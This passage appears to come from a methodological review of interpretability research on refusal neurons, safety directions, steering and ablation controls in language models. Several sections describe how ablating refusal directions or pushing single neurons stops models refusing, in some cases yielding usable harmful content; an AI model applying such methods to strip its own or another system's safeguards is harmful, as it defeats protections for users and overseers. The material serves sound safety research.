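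Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found a closer match between base and tuned models. They gave three base models harmful requests formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the tuned versions. Removing a refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but it did not work in LLaMA 1 7B.

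How often base models refuse depends heavily on the prompt. In the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format, and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful, polite assistant. In many of these refusals, though, the model said it didn't understand or couldn't help. This suggests that it would be better to compare the effect of ablating the neurons using a prompt that makes the base model refuse often.

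Commenters also questioned whether recent base models are really untuned. Qwen2's developers mixed instruction data into its pretraining. If they did the same for Qwen2.5, that might explain why its base versions refused more than Llama's. Such data is unlikely to be the only source of refusals in base models, because LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests even though its pretraining data predates ChatGPT.

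### Two baselines for one model

The refusal rates for tuned models are inconsistent between two tables in the same paper. The tuned Llama 3.2 1B refuses 43.4 percent of requests before any intervention in the table above, but 90 percent in the second table. The figures for Llama 3.2 3B are 57.6 and 84 percent, and those for the other six models differ by between 1 and 13 points.

Herring and colleagues explain that they used a smaller set of prompts to find the neurons for the first table. But the choice of neurons can't affect a baseline, which involves no intervention, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt format, the length of the answers or the classifier. This difference matters for the size of the effect, because ablation lowers refusals in Llama 3.2 1B by 23 points in one table and by 56 in the other. The direction of the effect is clear, because refusals fell substantially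 in all eight tuned models in both tables.

It is less clear how much the answers changed. Herring and colleagues also had a language model grade how fully each answer complied with the harmful request. Those scores rose by an average of 31 percent for Qwen but only 6 percent for Llama. Some of the Llama answers may have lost the phrases that the keyword classifier looks for without becoming more compliant.

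The paper, including its appendix, also doesn't report a random-neuron control. The fluency and knowledge scores make general damage an unlikely explanation, but refusal could be easier to disturb than fluency or knowledge. Herring and colleagues could have run a good control by ablating the neurons they had selected for naming capital cities and for subject-verb agreement, which were mostly in the same late layers. If that had not changed refusals, the evidence that the refusal neurons cause refusal would be much stronger.

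*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) includes such a control in its study of models that take images as well as text. The researchers use a probe only to screen for candidate neurons. They then replace each candidate's activation with an average and compare the effect with that of 300 control neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. They count a neuron as confirmed only if its effect stands out from the controls after correction for multiple tests.

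Random controls can have surprisingly large effects, so they are needed to judge how much of a result is specific to the layers a method chooses. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) copied attention outputs between runs on harmful and harmless prompts, which shifted the model towards or away from refusal. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few later layers chosen by their method, which removed 64 to 87 percent of the shift in three tuned models. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen later MLP layers removed 30 to 84 percent. The chosen layers did better in every comparison, but in one Gemma comparison the margin was only 87 against 84 percent.

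### Similar layers, different neurons

The claim that separation is similar before and after tuning rests mainly on where the selected neurons are. In Llama 3.2 1B, 82 percent of the base model's top 200 neurons were in the last three layers, compared with 87 percent of the tuned model's. But 86.5 percent of the tuned model's neurons for capitals and 82.5 percent of its neurons for grammar were also in those layers, so the pattern isn't specific to harm. It could arise because activations are larger in late layers, which would favour those layers in any ranking by raw difference in means.

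Most of the selected neurons differ between the base and tuned models. Only 17 of the 200 are the same in both versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5 3B. This is far more than the one or two we would expect by chance, but the experiment still mostly compares two sets of neurons, not one set whose role changed. Selecting the top 0.1 percent also guarantees a list of neurons in any model, however weakly they separate the prompts. Herring and colleagues describe the activation differences as comparable, but their tables give only the neurons' locations and overlap. A direct test would be to ablate the tuned model's neurons in the base model, and the base model's neurons in the tuned one.

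Weng and colleagues have better evidence that separation can stay much the same while the model's processing changes. In 18 pairs of base and tuned models, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of each attention block and MLP. Tuning produced no systematic increase in the probes' AUROC. They also scored how far a residual stream h favours refusal:

RES(h) = ln Σ exp(z_r) − ln Σ exp(z_c)

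The first sum runs over refusal tokens and the second over compliance tokens. Each z is the score the model's output weights would give that token if h were the final state. The change in RES when an MLP adds its output measures how much that MLP promotes refusal. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones shows how much more the MLP promotes refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

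Summed over layers, this selective promotion by MLPs rose after tuning in all 18 pairs. The score can detect a small push towards refusal even in a model that never refuses. However, it measures the model's internal state without ablating anything, and it covers whole MLPs rather than single neurons.

### Harmful prompts and refused prompts

A more basic difficulty with comparing the two models is that the same formula contrasts behaviours as well as prompts in the tuned model, but little more than prompts in the base model. Herring and colleagues' harmful prompts include "How do I make a fake ID?" and their benign ones include "How do I make a paper airplane?" These differ in topic and harmfulness. A tuned model usually refuses only the harmful one, whereas a base model rarely refuses either.

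Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of a part c that responds to harmful content and a part r that appears only when the model refuses. Its difference in means is c + r in a tuned model that refuses every harmful prompt, and c in a base model that refuses none. Ranking the tuned model's neurons by this difference can't separate those with a large c from those with a large r. The base model's ranking will pick out neurons with a large c, and changing those should change the content of the answer. This would explain Herring and colleagues' results even if no neuron changed its role.

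A crossed design separates the two by adding harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. Here are two invented neurons, H for harmfulness and R for refusal:

| Request | Activation of H | Activation of R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 0 |

The usual comparison includes only the top two rows, where H and R are identical. With all four rows, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives 1 for H and 0 for R. Subtracting the answered average from the refused average gives 0 for H and 1 for R.

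The extra requests are unusual, however, because a model is most likely to refuse a harmless request when it sounds harmful, such as one about how to kill a computer process. A neuron that responds to violent vocabulary could then be active on both the harmful and the harmless requests that the model refuses, and be mistaken for a refusal neuron.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, applied this design to the hidden states of tuned models. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template. At each position, they found the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of answered harmless ones, then checked which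 cluster the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless requests were each closer to.

At the end of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests, which is hard to explain by alarming vocabulary alone. At the end of the template, the states grouped by behaviour, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to harmless requests that it answered. If Herring and colleagues' tuned models had a chat template and their base models did not, their last-token measurements may have captured mostly refusal in the tuned models and mostly content in the base models.

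Each position gives a direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

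The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because the same vector that normally leads to a refusal produces an affirmative word here. The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous. A reader commented on the researchers' post about the work that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers accepted in reply that the direction may act shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. The model's judgement of harm could also have changed even though the answer stayed "No", because a direction that promotes the word "No" would produce that answer anyway.

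*HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

### The same prompts in 138 models

Keeping the prompts fixed and varying the model also removes differences in wording. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes for harmfulness on eight tuned models, then applied them without retraining to 138 versions of those models that had received further training on harmless data. Such training can weaken refusal as a side effect, and in 84 of the 138 versions it raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by at least 10 points.

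Probes at the end of the request separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. These versions show more clearly than the base models that behaviour can differ greatly even when separation is nearly identical. At the end of the template, the distance between the two groups (measured like Cohen's d) shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size where refusal had weakened, and 87 percent where it had not. The distance shrank more in versions where compliance rose more (rank correlation −0.87).

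Some of the near-perfect separation comes from the datasets. The original models' probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 on requests from other sources, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. Some of the change at the end of the template is general, since a probe for the length of the request also lost separation there, although its separation followed refusal much less closely.

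Even at the end of the template, AUROC never fell below 0.981, so AUROC alone would barely have distinguished models that mostly refused from models that mostly complied. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The shrinking distance may weaken refusal, or some other change may cause both.

An intervention can also hold the prompt fixed. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) runs a base model and a tuned model on the same text and, at each new token, replaces the activations of chosen neurons in the base model with those from the tuned one. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from training, and the base model has ample room to become safer. Applying this method to Herring and colleagues' neurons, with random neurons from the same layers as a control, would test whether the changes tuning made to those neurons' activations are enough to produce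 a refusal.

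## Neurons that change behaviour without separating the prompts

Neuron C in the toy network has the same activation on every prompt, so a search by separation would miss it. Other measurements can miss neurons too. A large change to a neuron's activation can switch the behaviour even if a small change does nothing, or if the neuron writes in a direction that seems unrelated to the behaviour.

Entropy neurons are an older example of the first kind. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes them. These neurons write long vectors in directions that the model's output weights map to almost zero, so they hardly favour any token over another. But the added length makes the final rescaling step shrink everything else in the residual stream, which makes the model less certain of its next word.

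### Pushing one neuron at a time

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Hongliang Liu (2026) added the write vectors of individual neurons to the residual stream in increasing amounts. Some neurons switched a behaviour completely. One neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B made the model answer in Chinese, even when the prompt told it to use only English. One in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply two numbers when asked to add them. Liu did the same with ten random neurons from each of these layers, in comparable amounts, and none of the 20 caused the switch.

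Each later layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, which removes its length and leaves its direction. What counts is therefore how far the push turns the stream towards the neuron's write vector. If the two start out perpendicular, as they very nearly do for most neurons, then

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

where θ is the angle between the stream and the write vector after the push, and g is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream. These are rough values for the points at which Liu saw something happen:

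| g | cos θ | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | Language and arithmetic switch; Gemma 3 4B's output breaks down |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | Pushes on refusal neurons reach half their effect |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | One neuron makes Qwen3.5-2B call simple sums "mathematically impossible" |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | Output of the Qwen and Llama models breaks down |

These pushes are very large. At g = 0.5, one neuron adds a vector half as long as the one the model has accumulated at that position. The result shows how the write vector can affect later layers, but not that the neuron has this effect on ordinary prompts, where its contribution is usually tiny. The large shifts in multilingual BERT had the same limitation.

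The results also depend on what counts as a changed behaviour. Liu tested six refusal neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 24 harmful requests each. Pushing one neuron made the model answer 62 percent of the requests fluently without refusing, but none of the answers contained usable instructions. Pushing three others made it produce usable content on 75 to 88 percent of requests. A test based only on refusal phrases, like the keyword classifier in the study of base and tuned models, could not distinguish these three neurons from the first.

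### What fails to pick out the controlling neurons

Liu measured the angles between the outputs of two of the neurons that control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and the direction along which refusal can be read from the model's activations. The cosines were 0.04 and 0.02, no larger than for random pairs of directions. So these neurons don't directly write a signal to refuse or comply, and later layers must turn their output into a change of behaviour. The arithmetic neuron is a partial exception, because its output lines up with the direction for its behaviour at a later layer.

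Being nearly perpendicular is no help in finding such neurons, because almost all the others are too.

Small pushes didn't help distinguish the controlling neurons from random ones either. Liu pushed neurons with g up to 0.45 and measured how far the model's internal state moved along the refusal direction as it wrote. The average score in Qwen2.5-3B was 0.16 for the controlling neurons and 0.13 for random neurons from the same layers, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 in Llama. One random neuron scored higher than three of the four controlling neurons. The controlling neurons seemed to stand out in an earlier version of the comparison, but only because the comparison neurons came from earlier layers.

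Gradient scores also did badly, ranking the arithmetic neuron last in a pool of 61. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of four known refusal neurons, while Liu's filter kept all four. The Qwen comparison probably favours the filter, because Liu usually finds candidates by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, and the filter starts with the same kind of comparison.

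Gradients can still help find causes, since ablation confirmed the agreement neurons that Arora and colleagues found with them. Attribution estimates what a neuron contributes at its normal activations, while Liu asked what a neuron could do at activations far outside that range, so there is no reason to expect the two rankings to agree.

However, the refusal neurons do separate the prompts. Liu ranked 301,056 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by the difference in their average activation between harmful and harmless prompts, and all six refusal neurons were in the top 50. This is partly to be expected, because Liu had found five of the six by this kind of comparison (the sixth came from an earlier paper). A refusal neuron with equal activations on both groups would not have become a candidate, so the study can't show how many controlling neurons a search by separation misses. It is still good evidence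 that gradients and small pushes can miss them.

Selecting neurons by how well they separated the prompts also produced many wrong candidates. Of 18 other highly ranked neurons, 13 either made the output break down before the behaviour changed or worked only in the wrong direction. The remaining five changed the wording of refusals without producing usable answers.

### A threshold, and the evidence for it

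Liu's explanation is that a controlling neuron switches the model from one stable behaviour to another. A small change to the neuron leaves the behaviour as it was, but later layers amplify a large enough change into a complete switch. The neuron selects a behaviour that the rest of the network can already carry out.

A second-order formula, like the one for correcting attribution patching, shows how a neuron can have no effect at first and a large one later. Let M be the model's preference for refusing, so that it refuses when M is above zero, and let c stand for cos θ. For fairly small pushes,

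M(c) ≈ M₀ + αc + ½βc²

α is the slope that a gradient measures, and β is the curvature. Suppose M₀ = 2, α = 0 and β = −20, so that M = 2 − 10c². At c = 0.1, M is still 1.9. It falls to 1.1 at c = 0.3 and just below zero at c = 0.45, where the model stops refusing. A gradient taken at c = 0 would give this neuron a score of 0.

The simplest evidence for a threshold is the number of refusals at each push size. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-3B, pushes of up to 10 units in either direction got past none of the refusals on 24 prompts. A push of +50 got past 13, and a push of −50 got past 4. But any yes-or-no outcome has a threshold, even if the preference behind it changes linearly. For example, if M = 2 − 4.5c, the model would refuse every time until c reached 0.44, even though a gradient would have found the neuron easily.

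The flat response to small pushes is better evidence, because Liu measured it on a continuous scale. But that scale was the refusal direction, and these neurons write almost perpendicular to it, so it could have missed an early effect. Liu names two other measurements that might have detected one, but tried neither: the gap between the scores of competing tokens, and the output of a trained probe.

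Liu tried to use the curvature formula to predict each neuron's threshold, or how hard it must be pushed, but the results didn't hold up across behaviours. Ranking 200 neurons by curvature also turned up neurons that did nothing when pushed. So far, the curvature is useful only for explaining why a gradient missed a neuron that is already known to work.

Some of the amplification comes from the text the model is continuing rather than from inside the network. When Liu pushed the language neuron just hard enough to produce Chinese, at a cosine of 0.20, the Chinese began after about 96 tokens. At 0.28 it began with the first token. The model mostly went on in Chinese after the push ended. It also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when Liu supplied a Chinese opening and pushed no neuron. In these tests the model always chose its most likely next token, so a weak push probably wouldn't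 change the output until a Chinese token was a close second. The Chinese already written would then keep the model writing in Chinese. The arithmetic switch, by contrast, never appeared before the eighth token, however hard Liu pushed, and mostly went away when the push ended.

Liu also made predictions in advance for 15 new neurons in five models, including whether each one could change refusal before the output broke down. Eleven predictions were right, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten, because ten of the neurons could do this.

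The theory predicts the point of breakdown somewhat better, with an average error of 0.14 in cos θ. But by the published figures, guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron would have given the same average error. The useful finding is that output breaks down when the added vector reaches a roughly fixed multiple of the stream's length, about a fifth as large in Gemma as in Qwen and Llama. Researchers still have to measure the push needed to change the behaviour for each neuron.

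Some evidence suggests that strong activations matter most in ordinary use too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on every run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range. An average over many prompts or tokens could easily hide a few such extremes.

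### How often a strong push does something

The 20 random neurons in Liu's control are too few to establish how often pushing a neuron hard changes a model's behaviour. Even if none of the 20 changes the behaviour, the true rate could be as high as about 16 percent. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, gives a much more reliable figure for one behaviour because its creators pushed every neuron in a model.

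The model was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons, or 442,368 in all. Researchers pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

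The pushes were as strong as Liu's. The creators started with g = 1.25 and lowered it to 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5 until the reply was coherent. By the formula above, these values give cosines between 0.45 and 0.78. Even the weakest push was about as strong as the one a typical refusal neuron needed.

The 3.9 percent is the share of pushes that produced a persona. The share of neurons that can produce one is between 3.9 percent, if each of them does so in both directions, and 7.7 percent, if each does so in only one. A researcher who picked 20 neurons at random from this model and pushed each one both ways would have a 55 to 80 percent chance of finding at least one that gives the model a new identity. A paper that reports only that steering a chosen neuron changed who the model said it was would therefore have shown very little, especially if its authors had tried several neurons first.

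The rate would be much lower for a more specific result. "Someone or something other than an AI" covers viruses, historical figures and much else, so a researcher who had predicted "a virus" before pushing the neuron would have much stronger evidence. Liu scanned 1,200 neurons in eight layers of Llama for one that would turn an ordinary answer into valid JSON and found none, although the model wrote valid JSON every time the prompt asked for it.

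A second search by Liu shows how a prompt can produce a false success. The model had to sort lists of numbers from smallest to largest, and Liu looked for a neuron that would reverse the order. The best neuron did so on two of 12 lists. In both lists the largest number came first, and pushing many other neurons reversed the same two. The pushes mostly disrupted the sorting, and on these two lists a disrupted answer tended to come out in descending order.

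The persona figure also comes from a single prompt. "Who are you?" is short and asks directly about identity, which may be unusually easy to disturb there. A neuron that makes the model say it is a virus in reply might do nothing when a user asks for help with an essay, and some neurons might have a large effect only on other prompts. We can't take 3.9 percent as the rate for refusal or for choosing a language. Each of those behaviours needs its own comparison with random neurons, pushed as hard as the chosen neuron and tested on the same prompts.

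The individual replies are also somewhat unstable. With strong pushes, about a third of them changed when only the other prompts in the batch were different, presumably because of tiny rounding differences. Clear personas were more reliable, and 536 of 580 came back when rerun in three different batches. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories, and no human has checked them.

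Steering along a direction can also change a model's behaviour without revealing what the direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered well towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt found these vectors by training, so a neuron's write vector may not behave this way. Still, a researcher who tested the first vector at only one strength would have named it after one task and missed the other three.

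### A control that matches activity

Random neurons are the usual control for an ablation, but they may be too weak a control. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They tested models that accept both speech and text, using recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture. The models had to choose between "The speaker is cognitively healthy" and "The speaker is cognitively impaired". They gave each model every item twice, with the options in both orders, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

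They chose the neurons by separation. For each combination of model and type of input, they took 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had judged correctly and confidently, and computed the share of positions in the input at which each neuron fired. They then ranked neurons by

|share for healthy speakers − share for impaired speakers|

Each set contained 0.5 percent of the model's MLP neurons, chosen only from those that fired more often in that set's class. Five of the eight models judged the speakers well enough to be included, which gave 24 sets.

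Zhao and colleagues zeroed each set and compared the result with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. A set passed if its effect differed significantly from those of the random sets on both the average probability of "impaired" and the log odds, after correction for multiple tests. Seven of the 24 sets passed, all in the expected direction. Some effects were very large. In a model called Kimi-Audio, zeroing one "healthy" set changed the verdict to "impaired" for 88 percent of the healthy speakers the model had previously judged correctly, compared with 16 percent for random sets.

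However, the ranking favours neurons that fire at intermediate rates, because a neuron that fires almost never or almost always can't have a large difference in firing rate. A random set includes many nearly silent neurons, and zeroing a neuron has no effect when it is silent. Suppose zeroing removes an average of 0.5 from each selected neuron and 0.1 from each random one. The selected set would then have five times the effect even if the output were equally sensitive to both.

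Zhao and colleagues therefore took the eight sets with the largest effects and drew 20 new control sets for each. They matched the neurons in every layer on how often they fired and on their average gate activation, without using the labels. Six of the eight sets still stood out from their controls, including the four with the largest effects. Since these controls were about as active as the selected neurons, activity alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The match isn't complete, because a neuron's contribution also depends on the second factor of its activation and on the length of its write vector.

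Information about the speakers' condition was spread across many more neurons than control over the verdict was. On one collection of recordings, linear probes trained on the selected neurons distinguished healthy from impaired speakers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. Probes trained on random sets of neurons did about as well. The selected neurons did better only when the probes could use very few neurons, and the evidence for that is tentative. So two sets of neurons can be equally good for detecting impairment even if zeroing one reverses the verdict and zeroing the other has little effect.

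Ablating the "healthy" neurons mostly pushed the model's verdicts towards "impaired", and had less effect on its ability to tell the speakers apart. It didn't change the model's judgements of the speakers' gender, so the neurons aren't needed for two-way choices in general. They seem to influence how the model answers this question, while the evidence for the answer is available in many other places.

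Neurons selected using speech also influenced the model's verdicts when it read only a transcript. Three of the four strongest sets still had a specific effect on a second collection of recordings, so the neurons probably don't respond only to recording quality or some other quirk of the first collection.

### Choosing neurons by what they read and write

All these searches begin with two groups of prompts or with a push. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic instead worked out what each neuron does and chose neurons by description. They looked at the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, an automated description of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron writes. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked neurons for a given purpose. The method needs no labelled examples, so a confound between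 two groups of prompts can't bias the selection.

This depends on being able to read a neuron's output, and the companion post gives some support for that. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Steering with the chosen neurons' write vectors worked about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They generally detected it better than a search for keywords or similar passages. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

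One might expect this ordering. A classifier can combine many weak signals, and a single neuron would carry only part of each. A steering vector only has to push later layers in a useful direction, and some neurons' write vectors evidently already do so.

These results don't establish that the same neurons are good for both detection and steering. Detection uses a neuron's activation, while steering uses its write vector. Steering with the write vector of the "John" neuron described earlier could make a model say "John", but the neuron's activation would be a poor detector of texts about people called John. To find out how often the same neuron is good for both, one would have to score each neuron separately as a detector and as a steering vector for the same behaviour, including neurons that had been chosen for neither.

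## Attention heads for arithmetic: what a successful intervention leaves open

An ablation can show that the output depends on a component without showing what the component contributes. If ablating a component damages arithmetic, that component may have carried the information that the operation was addition, or it may only have passed on the numbers.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried to distinguish these possibilities for attention heads. Each head in an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and adds a vector to the residual stream. That vector can point in a different direction on each prompt, whereas a neuron only scales a fixed vector. But researchers ablate, decode and replace heads and neurons in the same ways, so the same inferences can go wrong.

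### Four tests

Quirke gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters short problems on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times.

| Test | What Quirke did | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | Set the head's output to zero at every token | The model needs the head for these problems |
| Readability | Trained a simple classifier on the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
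| Repair | Zeroed the head, then restored its own activations at some positions | Where in the text the head's contribution is needed |
| Transfer | Copied its activations from a prompt that requires one computation to a prompt that requires another | The head carries the computation itself |

Most of the neurons in earlier sections were chosen because they separate prompts. Quirke instead chose attention heads by ablation, picking those whose removal hurt performance on one kind of problem more than on any other.

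The readability test was easy to pass, since random heads from the same layers distinguished the kinds of problem at least as well as the selected ones. The test also mostly concerned the kind of problem rather than the computation. In Mistral, a classifier on the five heads selected for comparisons recognised the kind of problem with 91 percent accuracy, but the leading head alone identified the particular comparison, such as "largest" or "closest", only 4 percent of the time.

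The repair test can also show only which positions matter, because restoring a head's activations at every position undoes the ablation.

### Moving addition into a subtraction problem

Clock problems in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a promising case for transfer. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on clock problems, and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind. Losing one nat, the unit of natural logarithm, divides a probability by e, or about 2.7. Correct answers to clock problems became about 6.5 times less likely, and those to other kinds of problem at most about 1.6 times less likely.

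Zeroing the leading head caused damage, and restoring the head at the prompt positions repaired 82% of it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. So the head matters mainly while the model processes the question, as we would expect if it helped select the operation.

Quirke then copied this head's activations from addition prompts into matched subtraction prompts. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, which made that answer more than three times as likely. Without a control, this would look like evidence that the head carries an instruction to add.

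The control copies from a prompt that requires the *same* computation as the target. In the example below, the target requires finding the time 2 hours before 5:00. The prompts are invented, but the last column gives Quirke's averages.

| Source prompt | Source's answer | Expected if the head carries only the operation | Measured change in the source's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours after 5:00 | 7:00 | More likely | +1.209 nats |
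| 4 hours before 5:00 | 1:00 | No change | +1.338 nats |

In the control, the source and target prompts both ask for subtraction, so copying the operation from one to the other should change nothing. But the source's answer rose slightly more (1.338) than it did with an addition source (1.209), so the cause of the rise can't be specific to addition. Impossible and wrongly formatted answers rose as well, and Quirke concludes that the patch transferred the source's general context. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference, but to show that the patch transferred the operation, the addition source would have to raise the answer clearly more than the control did, and it raised it less.

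This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where its only inputs are the tokens and their positions. It can pass on the numbers and words such as "after", but there are no earlier layers whose results it could use.

A second control uses a source with the same *answer* as the target. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) used this control to find out what MLPs contribute, pairing sums such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. At the last token, changing the outputs of MLPs in the middle and later layers had a large effect when the two results differed and a much smaller one when they matched. This is good evidence that these MLPs carry information about the result. Early layers had a large effect in both cases, as we would expect if they carry the numbers to be added.

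In Quirke's experiments, the same-answer control was again evidence against transfer. Copying Mistral's comparison heads from a prompt with the opposite comparison lowered accuracy from 73 to 64.5 percent, but copying them from a prompt with the same answer lowered it more, from 72.5 to 60 percent. The swap therefore disrupted the model even when both prompts had the same answer.

Both controls would work for neurons. If copying the activations of "refusal neurons" from a refused request makes the model refuse a harmless one, the researcher should repeat the swap using a request the model answered as the source. If refusals rise just as much, the neurons aren't carrying a decision to refuse.

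### What the failed transfers can't rule out

Several other heads passed the repair test but failed to transfer anything. In Llama and Mistral, restoring four of them at prompt positions repaired between 95 and 104 percent of the damage, but copying them to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by between −0.21 and +0.001 nats. A head that does the same job for both computations would give this result because, like neuron C in the toy network, it would be necessary but swapping it would change nothing.

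Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. No head transferred a computation cleanly, but this result is informative only if the method could have detected a transfer. Quirke checked whether it could with two positive controls, cases in which a transferable state was known to exist.

The first control used a function vector, an average activation taken from worked examples of a task. Adding the vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent, but it never worked when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The clock prompts also specified their operation, so this control doesn't show that the method could have overridden that operation.

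Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract. In one of the resulting networks, a single residual-stream vector carried the choice of operation. Shifting it by the difference in means raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 4 to 94 percent, while the best random shift of the same size raised it to 33 percent. The other two networks didn't form such a vector, so Quirke couldn't test the method on them. The random-shift control does cover overriding an instruction, but for a residual-stream vector in a tiny model rather than for attention heads in a large one.

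Quirke also tested a difference-in-means direction in Qwen, on problems of the form (a ± b) × c. The direction clearly distinguished plus from minus, but adding it produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials either way, from plus to minus or from minus to plus. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to 11 percent. For one of the two switches, the intervention hardly affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

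### Ablating the wrong thing

Before interpreting an ablation, a researcher has to check that the code removed the intended component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an existing program that didn't. An attention block joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output. In GPT-2 small, the effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. The equivalent mistake with an MLP would be to zero part of the block's output instead of its hidden activations.

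With the correct method, Huang zeroed each head on its own. For the top five heads, this lowered the log-probability of the right answer on a word-copying task by an average of 0.412 nats on new prompts, compared with 0.029 for random heads. It also affected arithmetic, though the average effect on copying was larger by 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), and by only 0.056 nats in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads matter for copying but may not be specific to it. Arithmetic is a poor comparison task here because GPT-2 got every sum wrong even before the ablation.

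### Activations the model never produces

Since zero may be far from a component's usual activations, part of the damage from an ablation may come from the strange value and not from the missing information, as Huang notes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the rest, and the correct output equals the activation. Replacing it with a constant c gives an average squared error of

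variance + (mean − c)² = 1 + (5 − c)²

The error is 1 if c is 5 and 26 if c is 0. Only 1 of the 26 comes from losing the distinction between 4 and 6, and the other 25 come from moving the activation far outside its usual range.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) avoids this extra damage by choosing the constant that leaves the model's loss as low as possible, so no other constant can make the component look less important. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) also tries a neuron's most common activation as the constant, since many neurons' activations cluster around a single peak.

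Even when every neuron has an ordinary value, the combination of values may never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues give the example of two neurons whose joint activations naturally lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Copying the first neuron's activation from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region, whatever its shape, unless it is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. Using a value from a paired prompt, which worked better than zero in several earlier cases, therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

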